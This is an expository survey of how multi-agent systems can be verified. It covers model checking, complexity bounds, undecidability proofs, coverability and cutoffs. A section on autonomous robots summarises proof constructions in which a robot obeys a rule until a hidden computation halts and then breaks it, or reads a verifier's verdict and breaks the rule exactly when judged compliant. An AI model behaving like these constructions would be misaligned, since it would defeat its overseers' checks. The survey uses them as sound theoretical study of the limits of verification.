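# Predictability and verifiability of multi-agent systems with unbounded inputs

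## What does it mean to verify or predict a system of interacting agents?

A multi-agent system is a set of components that act by their own rules and affect one another, such as robots in a warehouse, bidders in an auction or programs that exchange messages over a network. Verifying such a system means determining whether a stated property holds in everything the system could ever do. Predicting it means determining what it will do from a particular starting state, or how likely each outcome is. A computer can do both by brute force for a small system with a fixed number of parts. Both become harder when the number of agents, the inputs they receive or the time they run is *unbounded*, which means finite in each instance but with no limit fixed in advance.

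### Two trains and a tunnel

*Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, 2015) works through a standard example. Two trains run on circular tracks that both pass through a tunnel with room for one train, and a controller operates the signals. The trains and the controller are *agents*, components that each have a *local state*, receive inputs and act by a rule. A train's state is waiting, in the tunnel or away, and the controller's state is green or red. An *input* is anything that reaches an agent from outside, which in this example is the action of another agent. A train can enter the tunnel only in a joint step with the controller. The controller takes part only when it is green, and the step turns it red. When the train leaves, the controller turns green again.

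A *global state* consists of the local states of all agents and the state of whatever they share. This system has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 global states. A *run* is a possible sequence of global states starting from an initial state. If both trains start out waiting and the signal is green, runs visit only eight of the 18 states. In four of these the signal is green and the tunnel is empty, and in the other four the signal is red and exactly one train is inside. *Reachability* is the question of whether some run leads to a given state or set of states.

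Two properties matter to the passengers. There must never be two trains in the tunnel, and a waiting train should eventually get through. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, named the two types. A *safety property* states that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* states that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the difference exact. They treat a property as a set P of infinite runs:

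- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts the whole in P.

A crash in the tunnel shows at an identifiable moment that safety has failed, but no finite wait can show that liveness has failed, because the train may still go through later. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so verification research can concentrate on these two.

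A simple search can check the trains. It starts from the initial state, computes every state one step away, adds the new ones to a list, and repeats from each of those. If it finds a state with two trains in the tunnel, the path to that state is a *counterexample*, a concrete run that an engineer can study. If it runs out of new states without finding one, the property holds in all of the infinitely many runs. Here the search stops after eight states and finds no crash. This method is *model checking*, which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and independently Joseph Sifakis and a colleague, proposed in the early 1980s. The search can also go backwards from the bad states, in which case it proves safety if it runs out of new states without reaching an initial one.

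An infinite run through finitely many states must return to some state, so if liveness fails in a finite system, there is a path into a loop on which the good thing never happens. The trains have such a loop, in which train 2 enters, leaves and comes round to wait again while train 1 never moves. Whether this counts as a fault depends on the scheduling assumptions. When proving safety, Lamport allows runs in which the same process takes every step, since they do no harm there, but he rules them out when proving liveness. For the trains, it would be enough to assume that an agent that repeatedly gets the chance to act eventually does.

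### What exhaustive search costs

With twenty trains instead of two, the same design has about 7 billion global states, of which 11.5 million are reachable. In general, n agents with m local states each have up to mⁿ global states. Twenty agents with ten local states each have up to 10²⁰ global states, and a computer that examined a billion per second would need about 3,200 years to examine them all. Adding one more agent would increase that to about 32,000 years. Data also increase the number of states. A text of 1,000 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 words, can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different values, and an agent that can store any such text has at least that many local states.

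These figures are less conclusive than they look. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), puts the reach of plain enumeration at about a million states, yet reports checks of systems with more than 10²⁰ states and later more than 10¹²⁰. Instead of listing the states one by one, those checks used binary decision diagrams, compact data structures that represent a set of states by a formula true of exactly its members. The size of such a formula depends much more on how regular the set is than on how many members it has. For example, the set of all whole numbers above 5 is infinite, but three symbols describe it (x > 5). Even small devices can lack this regularity. For the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers, every binary decision diagram is exponentially large in n.

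Complexity theory measures how the time or memory an algorithm needs in the worst case grows with the length of its input. Here the input is the short description of the agents, not the graph of global states, which may be enormous. Five complexity classes recur in work on multi-agent systems.

- **P**: problems that an algorithm can solve in time bounded by a polynomial in the input length, such as n² or n³. "Efficient" usually means this.
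- **NP**: problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. The standard example is whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true.
- **PSPACE**: problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, but possibly in exponential time.
- **EXPSPACE**: problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory.
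- **Ackermannian**: problems whose cost grows like the Ackermann function, which outruns every tower of exponentials of fixed height. At the arguments 4 and 2 its value already has 19,729 digits.

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class translates efficiently into it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Each class in the list contains the ones above it. Clarke and colleagues note that the explosion in the number of states is unavoidable in the worst case if P differs from PSPACE. Almost everyone expects that they differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof of the more famous conjecture that P differs from NP would be enough, but that conjecture was still open in late November 2026, according to Maier (2026) in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had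 just proved its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, but this does not settle whether P differs from NP.

### All runs, or one

Verification can be easier than prediction, even though it might seem to require many predictions. Lamport's example shows why. A producer puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, and a consumer takes them out. The producer checks for room before adding a message, and the consumer checks that there is a message before taking one. Nothing controls the order in which the two act.

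Verifying this system means proving that the producer never writes into a full buffer and the consumer never reads from an empty one. Once the producer has found room, only the consumer can change the buffer until the producer writes, and the consumer can only make more room. So there is still room when the producer writes. The same argument with the roles exchanged covers the consumer. This proves the claim for every run, whatever its length and the size of the buffer. Testing such programs is hopeless, as Lamport remarks, because they have so many possible execution sequences. Two processes that take just 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways. We also can't predict how full the buffer will be after a thousand steps. It may be empty, full or anything in between, and no amount of computing will narrow that down, because the description of the system does not specify the order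 of steps.

If the order is random, we can again make predictions, in the form of probabilities. Suppose both trains are waiting whenever the signal turns green, and a fair coin decides which one goes. The probability that train 1 is still waiting after ten crossings is 1 in 1,024, and after twenty it is about one in a million. A verifier that ignores the probabilities still reports the run in which train 2 wins every toss as a counterexample to the claim that train 1 eventually crosses. Both results are correct, but the probabilities are what we need to estimate how long passengers will wait, while ruling out a collision requires a guarantee about every run.

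In the opposite case, a single run is easy to compute but the set of all runs is not. *Analysis Problems for Graphical Dynamical Systems* (Rosenkrantz, Marathe and colleagues, 2015) studies networks in which every agent is in state 0 or 1 and all agents update simultaneously, each by a fixed rule applied to its own state and its neighbours' states. In the paper's six-agent illustration, an agent takes the value 1 exactly when at least two of those states, including its own, are 1. Agents 1 and 2 start at 1 and the rest at 0. Agent 3 changes to 1 in the first step, agent 6 in the second and agent 5 in the third, after which nothing changes. A person can compute this run by hand. A run of 100 agents for 1,000 steps takes 100,000 rule applications, which a laptop does almost instantly.

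A single configuration that maps to itself would refute the claim that such a network never comes to rest, whatever its starting point. But n agents have 2ⁿ configurations, about 10³⁰ for a hundred agents, and Rosenkrantz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a resting configuration exists is NP-hard when the agents' rules can be arbitrary logical expressions. The same is true of many other questions about the network as a whole. The paper also shows that polynomial time is enough if the network is close to a tree in shape and each rule depends only on how many neighbours in each of a few groups are at 1.

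Prediction is easy in this example only because the number of steps is modest. In *On the Predictability of Coupled Automata*, Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1991) study how to predict the state after T steps, where T may have hundreds of digits, making it infeasible to run the system step by step. They give a polynomial-time shortcut for some rules of interaction and prove the problem PSPACE-complete for others. So neither verification nor prediction is simply a harder version of the other, and a result about one need not carry over to the other.

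### Four ways to have no limit

The systems discussed so far had finitely many states or, in the case of the buffer, were simple enough that the number did not matter. A system can have infinitely many states for four different reasons, which require different methods.

One quantity that can be unbounded is the number of agents. The controller's rule can be applied to any number of trains, so the design describes an infinite family of finite systems. Kouvaros gives robot swarms, auctions and voting protocols as cases where the designer does not know the number of agents. Checking two trains, then three, then four will eventually find a fault if some size has one. If no size has a fault, the checking never ends, and the sizes already checked don't justify a conclusion about the next one. Esparza, in *Analysis of Systems with Infinite State Space*, points out that one can also treat the whole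 family as a single system with infinitely many states.

The values that agents receive may also have no limit, such as a bid that can be any whole number or a message that can be any text. This is separate from how much the agents remember. An agent that reads arbitrarily long messages has only two local states if it remembers only whether the last message contained the word "stop". Another agent can receive only zeros and ones but store all of them in a growing list.

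Finally, time can be unbounded. The trains can circulate for ever and still visit only eight states, so exhaustive search can work even when a run never ends. It fails when something in the state keeps growing during the run, such as a clock reading or a log. *Three Case Studies on Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Esparza and Kreiker, 2010) divides the field slightly differently, into five "sources of infinity": data, control structures such as procedure calls, time, message buffers, and parameters such as the number of processes.

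Every real machine has finite memory, so every real system is finite. Esparza and Kreiker accept this but argue that the physical bound is too large to be useful in practice. A proof that holds for any buffer capacity also remains valid when the hardware changes. Still, large finite systems and unbounded ones differ in principle. A search through 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts would eventually end, and a better representation may make it feasible. If texts can have any length, no search can check them all one by one, so we need an argument that covers infinitely many cases at once.

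A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies an unsafe system, and *complete* if it certifies every safe one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects every system is sound and one that approves every system is complete. Exhaustive search of a finite system is both sound and complete, given enough time. For unbounded systems, one often has to settle for soundness, so a system that the verifier refuses to certify may still be safe. Kouvaros, for example, has a sound and complete procedure for a class of agents that all move in step, but his procedure for the general class of agents that act in turn is only sound.

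The third standard applies to the problem itself. A problem is *decidable* if one algorithm always stops and answers every instance correctly, and *undecidable* otherwise. Reachability is decidable in finite systems, however much computation it takes. It is undecidable in general when the state can include variables with no limit on their values because, as Esparza and Kreiker note, such systems include Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

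## Why can no single procedure verify every such system?

The obstacle already exists for single programs. The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* recounts that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves this problem in every case.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

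Suppose there were an algorithm, H, that always stops and correctly reports whether any program p halts on any input x. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H reports that p halts, D loops forever; otherwise, D halts. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

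The argument requires programs whose memory can grow. If a program has fixed memory and receives no further input, one can run it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, which means it will loop forever.

Rice's theorem extends the result to every *non-trivial* property of the function from inputs to outputs that a program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not, and no algorithm can decide such a property for all programs. For example, a test for whether a program returns 0 for every input would solve the halting problem. Given a program p and an input x, one can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs p on x and then returns 0. The new program returns 0 for every input exactly if p halts on x. The theorem does not cover questions about the text of a program or about a limited number of steps. It is easy to determine whether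 a program has more than a hundred lines, or whether it stops on a given input within a thousand steps.

Esparza (2014), in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, points out that Rice's theorem concerns programs with variables over an infinite domain, such as the integers. Programs that coordinate agents typically use only yes/no variables, or numbers no larger than the number of agents. Exhaustive search can therefore decide most questions about any fixed number of agents, but claims about every number of agents are still undecidable in general.

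### A row of agents as a tape

A Turing machine has a tape of cells that each hold one of finitely many symbols, a head that stands on one cell at a time, and a control that is in one of finitely many states. At each step, the machine looks up its control state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table of rules, which gives the symbol to write, the next control state, and the direction in which the head moves by one cell. Such a machine can carry out any computation that a modern computer can, because its tape never runs out.

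Esparza sketches how a row of agents can do the same. The agents all run the same program, the *template*, and each represents one cell. An agent's local state consists of the symbol in the cell, whether the head is there and, if it is, the machine's control state. For a machine with two symbols and five control states, an agent needs only twelve local states.

Suppose the head is on cell 7, the control state is q and the cell holds a 1. The rule for this case is to write 0, change to control state r and move right. Agent 7 changes its symbol to 0, sends the message "r" to agent 8 and records that the head has left. Agent 8 receives the message, records that the head has arrived and stores r. The other agents do nothing. The agents carry out this step of the machine with one message between neighbours, and there are only as many different messages as control states.

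Every cell starts blank, with the head on the first one. If the machine is meant to run on an input x, its first rules can write x on the tape. Each row of agents is finite, and the whole system stops if the head would have to move past the end. We define the bad state as the machine's halting state.

- If the machine halts, it has taken finitely many steps and used some finite number N of cells. A row of N agents therefore reaches the marked state, as does every longer row.
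- If the machine never halts, no row reaches the marked state. Each row either runs out of cells or repeats itself for ever.

A *parameterized system* is the infinite family of systems produced by varying the number of agents in a template. Reachability is decidable for each system in the family, but no algorithm can determine, for every template, whether some number of agents can reach a marked state, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. This is true even though every agent has a small fixed memory and receives messages from a short fixed list.

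A general verifier would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Turing machine can check these even numbers in order and halt at the first one that is not such a sum. The corresponding row of agents reaches its marked state for some number of agents exactly when the conjecture is false. The verifier would need no mathematical insight to settle this question or countless others of the same form.

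*Automatic Verification of Parameterized Synchronous Systems* (Emerson and Namjoshi) credits the general undecidability result to Apt and Kozen's *Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (1986) and to Suzuki (1988). According to *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* (Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues), Suzuki was the first to prove undecidability for identical agents in a ring. The agents pass a token in one direction, and whichever agent holds it can change the value written on it. *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem* (Namjoshi, 1998) shows that a token carrying one bit is enough for undecidability.

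The agents in Esparza's row are not quite identical, because each has an *identity*, a number i between 1 and N that appears in its code, as in "if i < N, send the message to agent i + 1". The number determines who an agent's neighbours are, and the links between neighbours keep the symbols in order. Suzuki's ring shows that agents with fixed neighbours don't need the numbers. Without any links between neighbours, a global state is just a count of how many agents are in each local state. A row of 20 cells with two symbols can hold 1,048,576 different texts, but a group of 20 interchangeable agents with two local states has only 21 global states. This loss of information makes it decidable whether any agent in such a group can reach a bad state.

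### Two agents with a counter each

If agents have unbounded memory, two of them are enough to rule out a single procedure that verifies every system. A *two-counter machine* has a finite control and two counters, each holding a non-negative whole number. It can add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or test whether it is zero and choose the next instruction accordingly. One agent can hold the control and one counter, while a second agent holds the other counter. The first agent sends "add", "subtract" or "test", and the second answers a test with "zero" or "not zero". The two agents need only these five messages and no outside input.

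Two numbers can replace a tape. If the tape has only the symbols 0 and 1, the cells to the left of the head can be read as a binary number L, with the nearest cell as the last digit. The head's own cell and everything to its right can be read as a number R, with the head's cell as the last digit. If the head writes a 1 and moves right, L becomes 2L + 1 and R is halved, rounding down. A counter machine can double a number by counting it down to zero and adding two to a spare counter at each step, and it can halve a number in a similar way. Three counters are therefore enough to hold L, R and the spare number, S.

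L, R and S fit into a single counter that holds the number 2ᴸ × 3ᴿ × 5ˢ. Adding one to L doubles this number, and L is zero exactly when the number is odd. The second counter serves as working space. This encoding is extremely inefficient. With ten 1s to the left of the head, L is 1,023 and the counter holds a number with at least 308 digits. But the halting problem has no time limit, so it is undecidable for two-counter machines too.

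Most undecidability proofs for large groups of agents use two-counter machines rather than tapes. Bloem and colleagues describe the standard construction, in which one agent acts as the control and n finite-state agents together store the two counters. For instance, a counter's value can be the number of agents in a particular local state. A counter that starts at zero cannot exceed n in n steps, so n agents are enough to simulate n steps.

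The hard part is the test for zero, because the controlling agent has to establish that no agent is in a given state. In a ring, a token can check every agent in one trip round. If agents only meet in pairs, the controlling agent can't infer from a lack of answers that the state is empty, because an agent in that state may not have had its turn yet. The ability to detect that no agent is in a given state often separates undecidable classes of systems from decidable ones.

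### Agents that never stop

Operating systems and network protocols are meant to run for ever, as Namjoshi notes, although running for ever is usually a fault in a program that is supposed to return a result. Rice's theorem does not apply directly to agents that run this way, because it concerns the function that a program computes from an input to a final output. A robot that reads its sensors and acts for as long as it is switched on has no final output, and there is no doubt about whether it halts.

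Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, prove a substitute. Their robots repeat a cycle of reading signals, computing for a bounded number of steps and producing an output, which may be to idle. A run is an infinite sequence of inputs and outputs, and a robot satisfies a property P if P allows every run that the robot can produce. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide from a robot's program whether it satisfies P, provided that P is non-trivial and *regular*. Regularity consists of two conditions:

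- a forbidden run remains forbidden if a finite period of idling precedes it;
- a forbidden run of nothing but idling remains forbidden whatever finite activity precedes it.

*Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) describes a robot program that obeys a given rule and, in every cycle, also runs 100 steps of some Turing machine's computation. If the Turing machine halts, a variable flips, and from then on the robot uses alternative commands that break the rule in some situations. The robot completes every cycle on time and responds to every input, but it obeys the rule forever if and only if the Turing machine never halts. A verifier that judged all robots correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

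The 2022 proof constructs such a robot for every non-trivial regular property. If the property permits idling, the robot idles while it simulates the Turing machine and starts violating the property if the machine halts. If idling violates the property, for example because every request must be answered, the robot complies with the property during the simulation and starts idling if the machine halts.

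Both conditions of the theorem matter. The simulated tape can grow without limit, so the robot needs unbounded memory or, as Wiedermann and van Leeuwen allow, a connection to an outside computer that has it. Some rules are not regular, such as "Do not move during the first ten cycles", because a forbidden run becomes acceptable if the robot idles for ten cycles first. This rule is decidable if there are finitely many possible signals, because only finitely many input sequences then fit into ten cycles, and one can try them all. A law that forbids something only until a fixed date is not regular either, although Wiedermann and van Leeuwen consider it easy to see that legality and adherence to ethical rules are regular.

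Both papers add an argument that does not involve the halting problem and covers any deterministic verifier, even one that is not an algorithm. In the 2021 version, a robot can send another robot either an instruction that satisfies the rule or one that breaks it. It calls the verifier to predict which it will send, then sends the other. The robot works like program D, except that it obeys or breaks the rule instead of halting or looping. In the 2022 version, the verifier tests the robot for a finite time and gives a verdict, and the robot then breaks the rule if and only if the verdict was that it complies.

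These arguments work only if the robot has access to the verifier's answer. The 2021 paper ensures this by requiring the verifier to need few enough computing resources that a robot can run it. An inspector can avoid the contradiction by keeping the verifier and its verdict from the robot. This does not help with a robot that runs a Turing machine alongside its other work, because that robot doesn't use the verifier.

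### Finding a fault and confirming that there is none

Showing that a system is unsafe is easier, in principle, than showing that it is safe. Suppose a computer can list the finitely many possible next steps from every global state. It can then check all runs of one step with one agent, then all runs of up to two steps with up to two agents, and so on. If a collision takes 40 agents and 1,000 steps, this search finds it by round 1,000. But if the system has no fault, the search never ends, as with the growing number of trains.

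Even with unlimited time, no procedure can confirm every safe system without ever confirming an unsafe one. If such a procedure existed, we could run it alongside the search for faults. One of the two would eventually stop on any given system, so together they would decide whether any system is safe, which is impossible.

A problem is *recursively enumerable* if some search eventually confirms every "yes" answer. Immerman's *Efficiently Reasoning about Programs* lists the halting problem as complete for this class, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. It lists the question of whether a program runs forever as complete for the *co-recursively enumerable* problems, for which some search eventually confirms every "no" answer. Safety belongs to this second class. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen similarly note that the programs for their robots that satisfy a non-trivial regular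 property are not recursively enumerable.

There is also no general way to compute how many agents are enough to check. Suppose one could compute, from each template, a number B such that a faulty template always shows a fault with at most B agents. Checking every size up to B would then decide the problem, which is undecidable. So for any formula for B, however fast it grows, some faulty template shows no fault at any size up to the value the formula gives.

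Liveness properties can be even harder to verify. With finite-state agents, a search through systems of increasing size will still find any violation, because the violation appears as a loop in a system of some fixed size. With counters, the global state may never repeat, so there may be no loop to find. If the property requires a two-counter machine to halt, a violation means that the machine runs forever, and no search can confirm that in general.

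### What the theorems leave open

Each of the undecidability theorems covers a class of systems that can simulate every Turing machine, and shows that no single algorithm can always stop and judge every system in the class correctly. A narrower class may well be decidable. Even for the full class, a verifier can be sound and useful if it is allowed to give up on some systems, but it will fail to confirm infinitely many safe ones. If it missed only finitely many, adding a list of them to the verifier would let it confirm every safe system, which the theorems rule out. The theorems do not show whether people would want to build any of the missed systems.

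Some rules can be enforced while a robot runs, even though no single procedure can verify every robot. Suppose a rule can be checked one action at a time and always permits idling. A filter that replaces each forbidden action with idling then makes every robot comply, including the one that runs a Turing machine on the side. The filter only has to examine an action the robot has already chosen, so it doesn't need to know what the program will do later. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen therefore go further than the proofs support when they conclude that there can be no "ethical governor", a module that keeps a robot from acting unethically while it runs.

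Undecidability does not apply to a single system. If one program always prints "safe" and another always prints "unsafe", one of them prints the correct answer for that system. The difficulty is finding out which one, and a proof about the system can show this, as Lamport's argument did for a buffer of any capacity.

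## When can a property be verified for any number of identical agents?

If agents have no identities or fixed neighbours, we can write a global state as a *vector* that lists how many agents are in each local state. If the number of agents is unbounded, there are infinitely many vectors, but for many systems we can cover them all in finitely many steps by comparing vectors with one another.

### Searching backwards from the bad states

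Suppose some agents share a resource that only one may use at a time. Each agent is either idle or critical (using the resource), and it needs a free lock to become critical. We write a global state as (free locks, idle agents, critical agents). Entering turns one free lock and one idle agent into one critical agent, so (1, 5, 0) becomes (0, 4, 1). Leaving reverses this. The system closely resembles the train tunnel, with a free lock in place of the green signal.

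A state is bad if it has two or more critical agents. Such a state is *at least* (0, 0, 2), meaning that each of its three numbers is at least as large as the corresponding number in (0, 0, 2). *Coverability* is the question of whether some run leads to a state with at least a given number of agents in each local state. Here, the question is whether the system can cover (0, 0, 2).

A backward search finds the states that can reach a bad state in one step, then those that can reach one in two steps, and so on. There are infinitely many such states, but the search only needs to record the smallest ones.

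1. Entering leads to a state of at least (0, 0, 2) if the state before it was at least (1, 1, 1). Leaving does so only if the state before it was at least (0, 0, 3), which is bad already. The search therefore adds (1, 1, 1).
2. Going back from (1, 1, 1), entering gives (2, 2, 0), which is new. Leaving gives (0, 0, 2), which is not.
3. Going back from (2, 2, 0), entering gives (3, 3, 0), which is at least (2, 2, 0), and leaving gives (1, 1, 1). Neither is new, so the search stops.

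The states that can lead to two critical agents are therefore exactly those that are at least (0, 0, 2), (1, 1, 1) or (2, 2, 0) in every component. With one lock and n idle agents, the system starts at (1, n, 0). This state doesn't meet any of the three thresholds, because the first two require a critical agent and the third requires two locks, so one lock is safe for every n. With two locks, the system starts at (2, n, 0), which is at least (2, 2, 0) once n is 2 or more. Two agents can then enter one after the other and both be critical at once.

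This method requires that any possible step remain possible when more agents are present, and that it then lead to a state at least as large as before. The smallest states then represent all the others. Esparza shows that this requirement holds even for broadcasts, to which every agent has to react. Extra agents may change their local states when they receive the message, but the original agents make the same moves as before, so the resulting state still contains the one reached without the extra agents.

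The search must also end. An ordering is a *well-quasi-order* if every infinite sequence v₁, v₂, v₃, … contains some vᵢ and a later vⱼ with vᵢ ≤ vⱼ. The whole numbers from 0 upwards have this property, because a sequence without such a pair decreases at every step and so can't be infinite. Vectors of a fixed length have it too. The search skips any vector at least as large as one already recorded, so it can't keep adding vectors for ever.

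It may take a very long time, though. A sequence of pairs can start with (5, 3), continue with (4, 1,000,000), count down to (4, 0) and then jump to (3, 10¹⁰⁰). Whenever one number drops, the other can restart from a much larger value. Longer vectors allow far longer sequences, which is how Ackermannian running times arise.

A system is called *well-structured* if its states have a well-quasi-order and adding agents never makes a step impossible. A test for zero destroys this structure. For example, if an agent may enter only when no agent is critical, adding a critical agent blocks that step, and the smallest states no longer represent the larger ones. A broadcast can move every agent out of a local state, but it doesn't reveal whether any agent was there. Coverability therefore remains decidable with broadcasts, while tests for zero can make it undecidable.

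### What each means of communication costs

Esparza ranks four means of communication by how hard it is to decide whether any agent can reach an unsafe local state. There can be any number of agents, each with finitely many local states. The ranking depends on who is certain to receive a message and on whether there can be a *leader*, a single agent with a role that no other agent can take.

| Means of communication | Who receives a message | All agents start alike | One leader at the start |
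|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | every other agent | decidable, Ackermann-hard | the same |
| Shared store with a lock | at least one agent | EXPSPACE-complete | the same |
| Meeting in pairs | exactly one agent | polynomial time | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Shared store without a lock | possibly none | polynomial time | NP-complete |

Starting with a leader makes no difference in the top two rows because the agents can choose one themselves. With broadcasts, the first agent to send a message becomes the leader, and every other agent that receives it becomes a follower. With a lock, the first agent to obtain it becomes the leader and writes "we have a leader" in the store.

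Agents that meet only in pairs cannot guarantee that at most one agent is critical, unless no agent can become critical at all. Suppose we give every agent in a run a double. Whenever two agents meet and change state, their doubles can do the same immediately afterwards. So if one agent can reach a local state, any number of agents can be in that state together. The lock example avoids this only because its single lock has no double. Doubling everything in (1, n, 0) gives (2, 2n, 0), which is unsafe.

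By the same argument, verification takes little computation. We start with a set that contains only the initial local state. In each round, we add every local state that an agent can reach from the set, either alone or by meeting another agent from the set. We don't need to count agents, because any local state in the set can hold as many as we like. With m local states, the set stops growing after at most m rounds.

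With a leader, exact numbers matter again, because the leader can move, for instance, exactly three agents from one local state to another. The group can therefore store numbers and calculate with them. Esparza cites a construction by Lipton in which a template of size about n² simulates a counter that goes up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ, or about 4.3 billion for n = 5. Since the agents store the number, a short template can work correctly with a billion agents and fail with ten billion. However, Rackoff proved that any coverable unsafe state can be covered by a run of at most doubly exponential length, so the problem can be solved in exponential space.

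A problem can have a good complexity bound even though some algorithms for it are slow. Karp and Miller's older method searches forwards, and when a sequence of steps can repeat and increase a count each time, it replaces the count with a symbol for "arbitrarily many". Esparza notes that this method can take non-primitive-recursive time on the same problems that Rackoff's method solves in exponential space. Bozzelli and Ganty showed that the backward search takes double exponential time on them.

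In a store without a lock, another agent can overwrite a value before anyone reads it, and a writer can't control how many agents read it. The group therefore can't store an exact number, even with a leader, and this lowers the problem's complexity to NP. The problem stays in NP even if each agent is a polynomial-time Turing machine. Esparza concludes that such a group can't divide an arbitrary exponential computation into polynomial shares.

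Small changes to the rules can make verification much harder or easier. In Java, a thread can wake one waiting thread with "notify" or all of them with "notifyAll", and it carries on even if no thread is waiting. Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder (2024), in *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols*, study agents that communicate this way. The argument with doubles fails for them, because a message that no agent received in the original run might wake one of the doubles. Coverability is EXPSPACE-complete with "notify" alone and Ackermann-hard with both. Guillou and colleagues prove that the problem is easier if no local state allows an agent both to send and to receive, which is a natural condition for Java because a waiting thread is suspended. Even with both kinds of message, it can then be decided in polynomial time whether an agent can reach a given local state,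 while covering a whole vector is PSPACE-complete.

### Properties other than coverability

The complexities in the table are for one type of safety property. *Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes* (German and Sistla, 1992) gives a procedure for verifying any property of a single agent's run expressible in a standard temporal logic, including liveness properties. The agents communicate in pairs. For one control process, such as the tunnel's controller, and any number of identical users, the procedure takes doubly exponential time. If all agents are identical, the time is polynomial in the size of the template and exponential in the length of the property.

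It is harder to check whether some number of agents can deadlock, that is, reach a state where none of them can act. An extra agent might meet a stuck agent and free it, so adding agents to a deadlocked state doesn't always give another deadlocked state, and the backward search does not apply. German and Sistla show that the problem is decidable but as hard as deciding whether a system of counters can reach one exact vector. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (Roupin, 2026) notes that this reachability problem is Ackermann-complete. The same difficulty arises when scheduling is assumed to be fair, as liveness properties usually require.

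Two of the combinations are undecidable. German and Sistla prove this for a control process with users if the properties can refer to several agents at once, as in "for every agent i there is an agent j such that …". According to Guillou and colleagues, safety properties are decidable for broadcasts but liveness properties are not. Whether a system is verifiable therefore depends on the property as well as the means of communication.

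### Cutoffs

An alternative to searching through vectors is to find a *cutoff*, a number of agents such that a property which holds up to that number holds for every larger number. In the lock example, the cutoff is two, however many locks there are. If two agents can't be critical at the same time in a group of two, they can't in a larger group either. Once a cutoff is proved, ordinary model checking of the few small systems up to that size is enough to verify the property for any number of agents.

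Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a cutoff for a class of systems in which each agent can act alone or take part in an action that all agents perform together. The properties can refer to several agents, as in "for any two robots i and j, whenever i has halted, i knows that j is in the goal region". An agent "knows" a statement if it is true in every reachable global state in which that agent's local state is the same. The cutoff is the number of different agents that the property mentions, which is two in this example.

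The proof compares a system of k agents, where k is the number of agents the property mentions, with a larger one. In any run of the larger system, the k agents follow a run of the small system, with pauses while the other agents act. We can also extend any run of the small system to the larger one by having every extra agent copy agent 1. Whenever agent 1 acts alone, the extra agents do the same right afterwards, so they are ready for a joint action whenever agent 1 is. The two systems then differ only in their pauses. The logic has no operator for "in the next step" because such an operator could detect the pauses and be used to count the agents. Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that including it makes the problem undecidable.

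In their example, robots advance in step along separate tracks from position 0. Each robot has a position sensor that may be off by one, and it halts when the sensor shows 3 or more. The goal region consists of positions 2 to 4. Their program took under 0.1 seconds to verify the property above for two robots, and hence for any number. With exactly 90 robots, ordinary model checking had not finished constructing the model after an hour. The check with two robots also refuted a stronger claim, that a robot which halts knows that the others have halted too. This claim fails because the robots' sensors may have different errors.

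This works only for a narrow class of systems. An agent can't hand something to one other agent, so even the lock example doesn't fit. Guillou and colleagues list cutoffs for other classes. One covers agents in a ring that pass around a token that carries no value. Others apply when an agent's step depends on the local states of the others, provided that the conditions are either all of the form "some agent is in one of these states" or all of the form "every other agent is in one of these states".

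Many systems outside these classes also have small cutoffs in practice, although nobody has proved them in advance. Abdulla, Haziza and Holík, in *All for the Price of Few*, describe a method that finds them during the search. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it does two things:

- It searches systems of k agents for a fault. If it finds one, the system is unsafe.
- It collects every combination of up to k agents' local states that might occur as part of a larger system. It keeps adding combinations that could follow from those already collected, until there are no more to add. If no bad state consists entirely of collected combinations, the system is safe for every number of agents.

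There are infinitely many larger system sizes, but Abdulla and colleagues prove that it is enough to consider slightly more than k agents at a time, typically k + 1, because a step usually depends on only one or two other agents. The method is sound, and it is complete for a large class of well-structured systems. It also handles agents arranged in rows, rings and trees. The problem is undecidable for these arrangements, so the method may run forever on some safe systems. It stopped on every benchmark they tried, typically with three or four agents. That is good evidence about the mutual exclusion and cache protocols they tested, but it doesn't imply that three or four agents are enough for a new design.

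### Trees and shared counters

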